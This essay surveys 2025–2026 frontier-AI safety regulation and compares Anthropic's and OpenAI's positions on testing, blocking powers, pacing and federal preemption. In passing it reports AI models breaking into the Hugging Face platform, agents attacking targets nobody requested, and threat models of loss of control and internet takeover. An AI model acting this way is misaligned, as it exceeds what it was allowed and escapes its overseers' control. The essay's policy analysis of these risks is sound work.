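# Should frontier AI developers back stronger regulation and safeguards than their peers?

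## What it means for a developer to back stronger rules than its peers

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies also train very large models. These systems write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help a criminal break into a bank's network or an amateur work on a biological weapon. Many researchers also fear loss of control, in which a model evades the people who should be directing it.

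Rules aimed at these dangers are recent. California's legislature passed a first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report led to another bill, SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 much narrower than the vetoed bill and its approach "very light-touch". SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed very similar legislation, the European Union has begun to enforce its own rules, and President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026.

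Developers have consistently disagreed about regulation. Some have asked for stricter rules than legislators were proposing, or have restricted themselves before any law required it. Others want one set of national rules for the whole industry, or prefer to publish their models openly. Some critics would keep companies out of rule-making entirely. It is hard to judge between these positions without knowing what "going further" means in practice.

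### Three senses of backing

A developer can adopt stricter safeguards itself, for example by testing a model for longer or refusing some customers. It can call publicly for stricter laws. It can also support the stricter of two bills that legislators are considering. A company can easily do one of these without the others, though people often treat them as a single attitude.

A developer can back stricter laws than its peers without adopting stricter safeguards, as two 2026 Illinois bills illustrate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, so long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires a yearly outside audit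 and sets fines. A developer that supports SB 315 over SB 3444 may not have changed its own testing, and it may privately think that both bills go too far. A competitor could have stricter safeguards but back weaker rules, for example by holding a model back for two months of extra tests while telling legislators that no law should force anyone to do the same.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law is an example of public advocacy that is stricter than current law in one respect and potentially looser in another. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI asked for a mandatory government evaluation before release, while the executive order of the same week included only a voluntary one. The request binds nobody, including OpenAI, until Congress acts on it. The blueprint would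 also have Congress override state laws on the same risks, and Khan warns that this could leave a gap if the state rules disappeared before the federal tests existed.

Supporting a bill can require little change from a developer. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a company with one could support the bill and keep operating much as before.

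The comparison with peers also changes over time, because a position that sets a developer apart one year may be ordinary the next. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 because transparency was the right aim while it was still unclear what form the risks would take. By June 2026, OpenAI was recommending the same three measures to Congress as a foundation for national law, and Anthropic was asking for more.

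### A ladder of strength

Proposals differ in how much they limit a company's control over whether to build and release a model. Most proposals from developers and their critics fall into six steps, from weakest to strongest.

1. Disclosure: the developer publishes its safety framework, which says which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and reports on the risks of each model.
2. Incident reporting: the developer tells a public authority when something has gone badly wrong.
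3. Mandatory third-party testing: an outside organisation examines the model or the company's practices, whether or not the company would have invited it.
4. Blocking power: officials can stop a release or reverse one.
5. Limits on pace: developers deliberately slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but development continues.
6. A halt: developers stop training more capable models altogether, for a fixed time or until they meet some condition.

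Audits belong at the lower edge of the third step. An auditor in Illinois will check whether a company has done what the Act and its own framework require. This differs from measuring whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and a company could pass the audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

OpenAI's blueprint reaches only the third step. In Khan's reading, the government evaluator could not block a model, and a developer could release the model if the evaluator missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, reaches the fourth step. Amodei compares it to aircraft certification. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.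 Amodei says stronger measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, but does not ask for them now.

A bill can also weaken before it becomes law. New York's RAISE Act required third-party auditors when legislators introduced it, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. "Supporting RAISE" therefore means different things depending on when a developer supported it.

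A rule's effect depends on enforcement as well as strictness. Khan observes that a mandatory evaluation binds developers only as far as the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A modest reporting duty enforced by a well-funded regulator may change more behaviour than a blocking power that nobody is equipped to use.

### How developers release their models

Employees use a new model for research and coding before any customer does, and the developer may keep it internal for months or permanently. The developer can then give access to a small group of trusted partners, often security specialists who can repair weaknesses the model finds before a wider release. In a wider release, the model is usually closed, meaning that users reach it through the developer's own service or its partners. The developer keeps the weights, which are the model's learned parameters, so it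 can watch for misuse, tighten a safeguard or withdraw the model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A power to block releases works well against an open release only if officials use it before the weights are published.

In late 2026, the strongest public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all closed. Anthropic offers its top model in two forms. It sells Claude Fable 5.2 generally, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and lets organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. The strongest open-weight models come from China, where DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are among the companies that have published weights. Among large American companies, Meta did the most to popularise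 open release, through its Llama models, and Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron family. Several companies release both open and closed models, so it is often more accurate to describe a model's release strategy than a company's. Google and OpenAI have published weights for smaller models while keeping their best ones closed, and xAI sells its current Grok models as a service after publishing the weights of older versions.

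The American state laws cover most of this range. They define deployment as letting outsiders use a model, change it, copy it or build it into other programs, so open releases and paid services both count. Lending the model to an outside evaluator does not count, and neither does purely internal use. Large developers must still send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

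### The rules in force in December 2026

The three state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, the developer is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

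Every covered developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. A large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The risks covered are those of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In such an incident, a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

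| Measure | Outside examination | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None required | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | None required | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
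| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can evaluate a model | Without undue delay, for models with systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government access | None | None | Signed 2 June 2026 |

None of the three states sets a minimum level of safety. The developer chooses its own safeguards, and the state can fine a large developer that does not follow them. A company that writes precise, demanding promises into its framework therefore takes on more legal risk than a competitor that writes vague ones. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), nevertheless considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

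The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower than it sounds and could exclude plenty of alarming events. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts without any injury, but only if the model used it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public will see only anonymised yearly summaries, the first due from California in 2027.

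New York adds a registration duty. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement of its ownership and pays a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The regulator can also add reporting rules without returning to the legislature, which could make the Act stricter over time. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the original signature to 19 December 2025 and the final amendment to 27 March 2026. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New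 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois went furthest by requiring an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states, and DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, found no other American AI law with such a requirement. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, though it may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. In the text that the Illinois Senate engrossed, the duty to publish a framework also does not take effect until 2028.

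The European rules require every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for free and open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

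Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and order corrections. It can also require a provider to take a model off the market, according to the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. On paper these powers put the EU on the fourth step of the ladder, although developers need no permission before a release. But the Commission has few staff to use them. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The limits of European oversight were already visible in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had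 steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

The United States has no equivalent federal statute, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mainly with cybersecurity. Under it, agencies must build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order's terms, none of this may be read as a mandatory licence.

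But on 12 June, days after that assurance, the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate legal power, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

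## The case for going further than other developers

In June 2026, Anthropic was asking Congress for a law that would let the government block dangerous releases. That same month, the Commerce Department made the company withdraw two models. Anthropic argues that developers learn about new dangers before anyone else, that those who slow down alone lose ground to competitors, and that only law can bind every competitor at once. It concludes that a developer that believes the dangers are grave should ask for laws that restrict its competitors and itself. People at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta accept much of this argument.

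### The argument step by step

Developers learn of a model's dangers first because their employees use and test it before outsiders can. Anthropic says that in 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Outsiders without access to the model could not have measured this themselves. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, points out that companies have no clear business reason to publish how they train their models, although good regulation probably depends on those details.

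Knowing early what a model can do does not make a developer good at predicting the next danger. Amodei admits that Anthropic has struggled with this in its own safety policy. When a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, he writes, trivial items can take up 95% of the compliance work while the list omits some of the largest risks. Developers' early knowledge is therefore a better reason to require them to disclose what they know than to let them design the rules.

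The second step in the argument is that competition discourages developers from slowing down alone. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. A developer that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose customers, researchers and investors to a competitor that does not, and the dangerous capability is still developed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier developers, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton writes that this pressure leads every frontier company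 to invest too little in safety, and he does not exempt Anthropic.

Amodei argues that voluntary promises cannot remove the pressure, because a single company that breaks them can endanger the public even if all the others behave well. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Competitors could try to agree on limits among themselves, but Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

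An American statute does not bind a developer in China. In Stanton's account, Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with measures that slow Chinese developers: export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on remote access to data centres, and better protection for model weights and trade secrets. If those measures work, American companies can take more time, but if they fail, the United States could lose some of its lead because of stricter rules at home. The approach therefore depends on foreign policy as well as regulation.

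The conclusion applies only to a developer that takes the risks seriously. A company that thinks the risks are small or distant can consistently reject it. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, accepts that government action can coerce people who doubt the risks, and that the doubters may be right. He calls voluntary safeguards "a no-brainer" but wants more evidence before governments impose heavy rules. Some of Anthropic's critics think its leaders' beliefs oblige them to do more. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), So8res, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to build it.

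### How one company's support could matter

Anthropic's defenders make three further claims about why its support for a law would have any effect. One is that governments listen to successful companies. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critique, lists among the points in Anthropic's favour that commercial success is useful for influencing policy. Frazier likewise thinks policymakers should consider Amodei's views, but with some scepticism, because his company's value is rising fast and this may colour his analysis.

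Support from a developer also makes it harder for other companies to call a rule unworkable. If companies tell a legislature that no developer could let outside evaluators work among its staff, a developer that already does so is a counterexample. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Its example shows only that a large, well-funded company can bear the cost.

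The third claim is that good practice spreads, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". He gives the fullest version of the theory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, that Anthropic's responsible practices attract talented staff and so put pressure on competitors to match them, and that its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry. He stresses that the term does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

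Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of a practice they admired, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He names neither the practices nor the companies, so his account is hard to check. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead competitors about its importance.

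The race to the top is also in tension with the claim that competition punishes restraint, because a developer has less need of a law if the market rewards good conduct. Amodei holds that both forces are real and that the race to the top counteracts the race to the bottom. The two claims fit together best if they concern different practices. Competitors may well copy a safety report that costs little to produce and helps with hiring, but few would copy a decision to delay a profitable model by six months. The argument for a law is strongest for practices like that delay.

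### From disclosure to aircraft-style testing

Anthropic asked for much less in earlier years, and Amodei defends this. He writes that while the risks were still unclear in 2023 and 2024, a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a statute than in a company's own policy. For these reasons he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, the vetoed California bill.

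Amodei makes a different argument against slowing down in those years, asking what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Requiring disclosure suited this uncertainty. In June 2025 Amodei urged Congress to write transparency rules instead of freezing state regulation for ten years, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Anthropic then proposed requiring large developers to write and publish "Secure Development Frameworks", as PPC Land reported. The plan was to collect evidence first, then use it to write more precise laws. In January 2026 Amodei still recommended limited rules "while we learn" whether the evidence supported stronger ones.

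By June, Anthropic's CEO thought Mythos Preview had provided the evidence for stronger regulation by showing that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security, and he expected biological risks to follow soon. He therefore moved from calling for disclosure to calling for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous AI, modeled on aircraft certification. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

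Anthropic changed its position partly because of evidence, but this history also shows a weakness in waiting. Amodei argues that AI can go from an amusing toy to a transformative technology in the years that Congress takes to act. A developer that waits for clear proof before asking for a law will probably get the law late, and he conceded in June that policy was at least a year behind. Anthropic now recommends that an agency review the scope of the rules every year, which would reduce the risk of locking in the wrong ones. Legislators could have considered the same solution in 2024. Amodei's best reply is that most policymakers and companies would not have accepted anything stronger than disclosure at the time.

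### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Alongside the June essay, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations mainly for the US federal government. It is stricter than the state laws in most respects.

| | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Size of company | Heavier duties above $500 million in total revenue | Applies only above $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
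| Regular publication | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, plus a risk report every six months |
| Outside examination | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois only | Independent review of the developer's risk assessments |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days |
| Power to block a model | None | Several options |

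The duties apply only to developers that meet both the computing threshold and one of the two size thresholds. Unlike the state laws, this excludes small companies completely. The research-spending threshold would cover a wealthy company that has not yet earned much from AI.

The framework covers the four risk areas in Amodei's essay: biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and automated research. Developers would have to report any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. A loss of control would still count only if it caused death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified under that clause.

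The developer must test its own models and publish the results. Within six months of the law's passage, it must also engage at least one independent evaluator, who can use its most capable models, read its unredacted risk report and question its staff. The evaluator then publishes a review stating whether it disagrees with the developer's main conclusions. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist and that companies might choose the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

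**Blocking.** An agency could act against a developer for any of four reasons:

- The developer did not complete or publish the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models "as deployed".

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

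Anthropic presents these powers, and some limits on them, as options that legislators can "mix and match". One limit would make the agency go to court for every remedy, and another would forbid it to act on its own judgement of a model's risk. A legislature that chose both would create a much weaker regulator than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Aviation authorities certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, but the framework does not require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model. Anthropic also says governments could begin with a lighter approach.

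**State law and liability.** Under the framework, Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only on the subjects the federal law covers. Compliance would not protect a developer from lawsuits. The framework is stricter than OpenAI's blueprint on both preemption and the power to block.

The framework's second half covers society's defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling respirators and repairing old software. These measures would help against an attack made possible by any model, including one from a developer the rules do not reach. Anthropic also shared a draft bill based on the framework with a few congressional offices. After the draft leaked in October, the company's federal affairs lead said it left out some of what Anthropic wanted, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does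 Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

### Pacing and the five principles

Three months after the framework, Amodei decided that testing individual models was not enough. In his September essay he called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting training, and gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI across the industry, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

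His plan had three steps. First, every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that outsiders could verify its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law required it. Third, the United States and its allies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

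Amodei, who had once asked what to do with extra time, now argued that current models are capable enough to reveal how alignment fails, so even one or two more years of research could greatly reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks instead that a very low level of risk requires many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

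On 30 November, about a month before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, and it can also block internal training and use.
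3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power over internal training and use goes well beyond the June framework, whose remedies concern deployment. It responds to the new worry about self-improvement. A developer can use an unreleased model to build a stronger one, so a check that applies only at release could come too late. Amodei also wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

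For the speed limit, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and has delayed training its next model. Lifland welcomes the idea but expects a modest effect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Those figures are highly uncertain and depend on the generous assumption that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

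The two also disagree about how to carry out the fifth principle. Amodei would block a model that passes a capability threshold unless its safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's method depends on judging how safe a model is, which is difficult with current science, while a cap on computing power would slow both careful and careless developers.

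### Support from other developers

Anthropic is not alone in accepting the argument about competition. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, two months before Amodei's essay, called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories a day later. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

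Support was uneven across the companies. In a copy of the signatory list from the day of publication, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording and had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reported. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a hostile account, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours of its publication.

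These endorsements did not commit anyone to slowing down. The signatories asked for the tools to slow development if that became necessary, and a chief executive can agree with an essay without changing what the company does. Leaders at several companies accept that they face a shared problem, but Anthropic has gone further by saying that the government should be able to stop a particular model, including one of Anthropic's own. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement but also wanted developers to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

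### Does influence require a place at the frontier?

The four steps explain why a company that already builds frontier models should support stricter laws, but not why a company that fears such models should build them. Anthropic answers that it has more influence over other developers and governments when it is among the leaders, but this is the weakest premise in its case.

Amodei himself qualifies this argument in a footnote to the November essay, writing that the race to the top still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. He also acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes from this that a developer could set a good example from second place, and adds that Anthropic currently encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the non-profit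 Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

Organisations that train no frontier models can also shape policy, as they did with the expert report behind SB 53. Amodei names METR, an independent evaluator, as the kind of organisation that should check whether developers keep their promises, and Benton left Anthropic to work there. But unless the law requires access, outside evaluators can examine a company closely only if it lets them in.

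Anthropic's defenders reply that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part, so they would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. Amodei adds that abstaining could hand the technology to authoritarian states. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. To justify the strategy, that benefit has to outweigh the harm from a faster race, but nobody can observe how quickly AI would have advanced without Anthropic. CA23 rejects the strategy, partly because Anthropic seems likely to have less than a month's lead to spend on safety research when it matters most.

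Someone who rejects the premise can still accept the case for stricter laws. Lifland thinks Amodei is wrong to oppose a pause but supports his proposals for risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. Lifland also supports the power to block models, despite "many huge problems" with it, because the alternative is trusting companies to judge their own work.

But the premise does affect how far a developer is likely to go. A company that believes its influence depends on staying at the frontier has a reason to resist any rule that would make it fall behind, however useful the rule is. Coordinated pacing avoids this conflict because it slows all developers together. Amodei recommends it partly because he thinks developers could then do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

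## The case for moving with the industry under common national rules

A developer can agree with Anthropic that only law binds every competitor and still decline to ask for stricter rules than its peers will accept. OpenAI has argued for this position most fully. It wants Congress to write one set of rules for the most advanced models, with mandatory government testing but no government veto, and states to stop legislating on the same risks once those rules exist.

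Recent state legislation gives this view some support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law. A company that wants a statute soon therefore has reason to back one that can pass. But what can pass changes quickly. Illinois enacted an audit requirement soon after New York dropped one from the RAISE Act.

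### Reasons not to set the pace alone

OpenAI's most principled argument, made in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, is that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". Nobody elected the leaders of AI companies, and they cannot see the classified intelligence that governments use to judge a threat. This is a good reason to distrust a developer that tries to set the whole industry's standards by itself, but a weaker objection to one that asks Congress for a strict law, because Congress can refuse.

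OpenAI also applies the principle only in part. Under its plan, a developer could release a model even after government testers warned against it, so the developer would make the most important decision. Khan adds that legislators need the expertise to develop policy themselves, since merely ratifying companies' proposals would not be democratic in spirit.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes the practical argument that conflicting state laws are hard for regulators to enforce, confuse consumers and take money away from safety, especially at small companies. Until Congress acts, he wants states to adopt matching rules on incident reports, independent audits and published safety frameworks that include risk assessments. He warns against "policy creep" beyond these and says that a "performative or virtue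 signaling approach" will not produce a durable standard.

For frontier safety, the patchwork has so far been a modest burden, because the three state laws are very similar and exempt small companies from their heavier duties. In *AI Federalism*, a history of how Congress has overridden state technology laws, the legal scholar Bullock (2025) described the burden of state AI regulation as speculative, because the laws then in effect required little of developers. State laws differ more on subjects such as chatbots for children and automated decisions about individuals. But OpenAI's blueprint would leave youth protection to the states, so it would remove little of the variation companies complain about.

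Early rules can also write the wrong tests into law, as Amodei feared in 2023 and 2024. The danger remains, because there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Bullock accepts that premature regulation can lock in mistakes, and his history of electricity shows why a lawmaker in 1890 could not have sensibly divided responsibility between towns, states and Congress. In the 1880s, power stations had to stand within a few miles of their customers, and towns regulated them. Alternating current later carried power much further. States took over regulation from 1907, and Congress put the interstate trade under federal regulation in 1935.

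Bullock, however, concludes from the same history that if Congress cannot foresee which rules AI will need, it cannot foresee which state rules to forbid either. He recommends that Congress override narrow, well-understood categories of state law, and only as it decides what federal policy should replace them.

The last major argument is competition with China. Lehane says that a patchwork would undermine American innovation and slow the spread of AI built on democratic values. The competition is close. In July, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot had shocked the world with its Kimi K3 model. But a three-month delay to a model sets the United States back equally whether a federal or a state rule causes it. The argument therefore favours light rules more than uniform ones. It is weak against a duty to publish a safety framework, which takes hardly any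 time away from building models, and much stronger against a long compulsory test before release.

### OpenAI's blueprint, provision by provision

Under the approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states try out a common set of rules, Congress adopts them nationally, and the national law then overrides state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". The federal law would require developers to assess severe risks, put safeguards in place, publish their frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and secure unreleased weights. It would be stricter than current state laws in at least one respect, because developers would have to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights even if nobody was hurt.

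**Government evaluation.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models' abilities, safeguards and remaining risk before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments", a much weaker power than the licensing OpenAI called for in 2023. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

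Publicity might restrain a company that cares about its reputation, and the threat of lawsuits might restrain it further. Khan thinks this combination is workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic, which a court cannot undo by awarding damages.

Congress would set a time limit for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from an agency that stalls, a reasonable fear when the agency is new and small. But Khan points out that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

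Much would depend on CAISI's appropriation, which is $15 million a year, according to Lori Trahan's office (2026). Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed raising it to $100 million in a draft House bill released the same week as the blueprint. Khan expects even that budget to be strained, mainly because CAISI must compete with the developers for the same few experts.

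Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed the law and its own framework. CAISI would also certify outside organisations to make periodic technical assessments of a company's internal use of its models and its progress towards recursive self-improvement. These assessments would catch dangers that a test before public release would miss. But few qualified assessors exist, and Khan asks why the government should build a private market to examine roughly five companies when its own staff could do so faster and more independently.

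OpenAI says the law should preserve accountability for severe harms, with no "blanket safe harbors". That appears to exclude a liability shield as broad as the one in Illinois's SB 3444. But the blueprint contains no standard of care, so it is unclear how careless a company would have to be to owe damages. It also doesn't specify who could sue or whether a company could cite its compliance as a defence.

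OpenAI also wants legal certainty for developers that share safety information. Khan reads this as a request for protection from antitrust law. Existing protections cover narrow facts about cyberattacks, and she warns that a broader exemption could let competitors coordinate the timing of model releases.

### Preemption before the tests exist

Khan's main finding is that Congress can override state laws on the day a statute takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests, definitions and certified assessors that are supposed to replace them. In the meantime, developers could face no working state or federal law. California would lose rules it already enforces, and Illinois's first audit might never happen.

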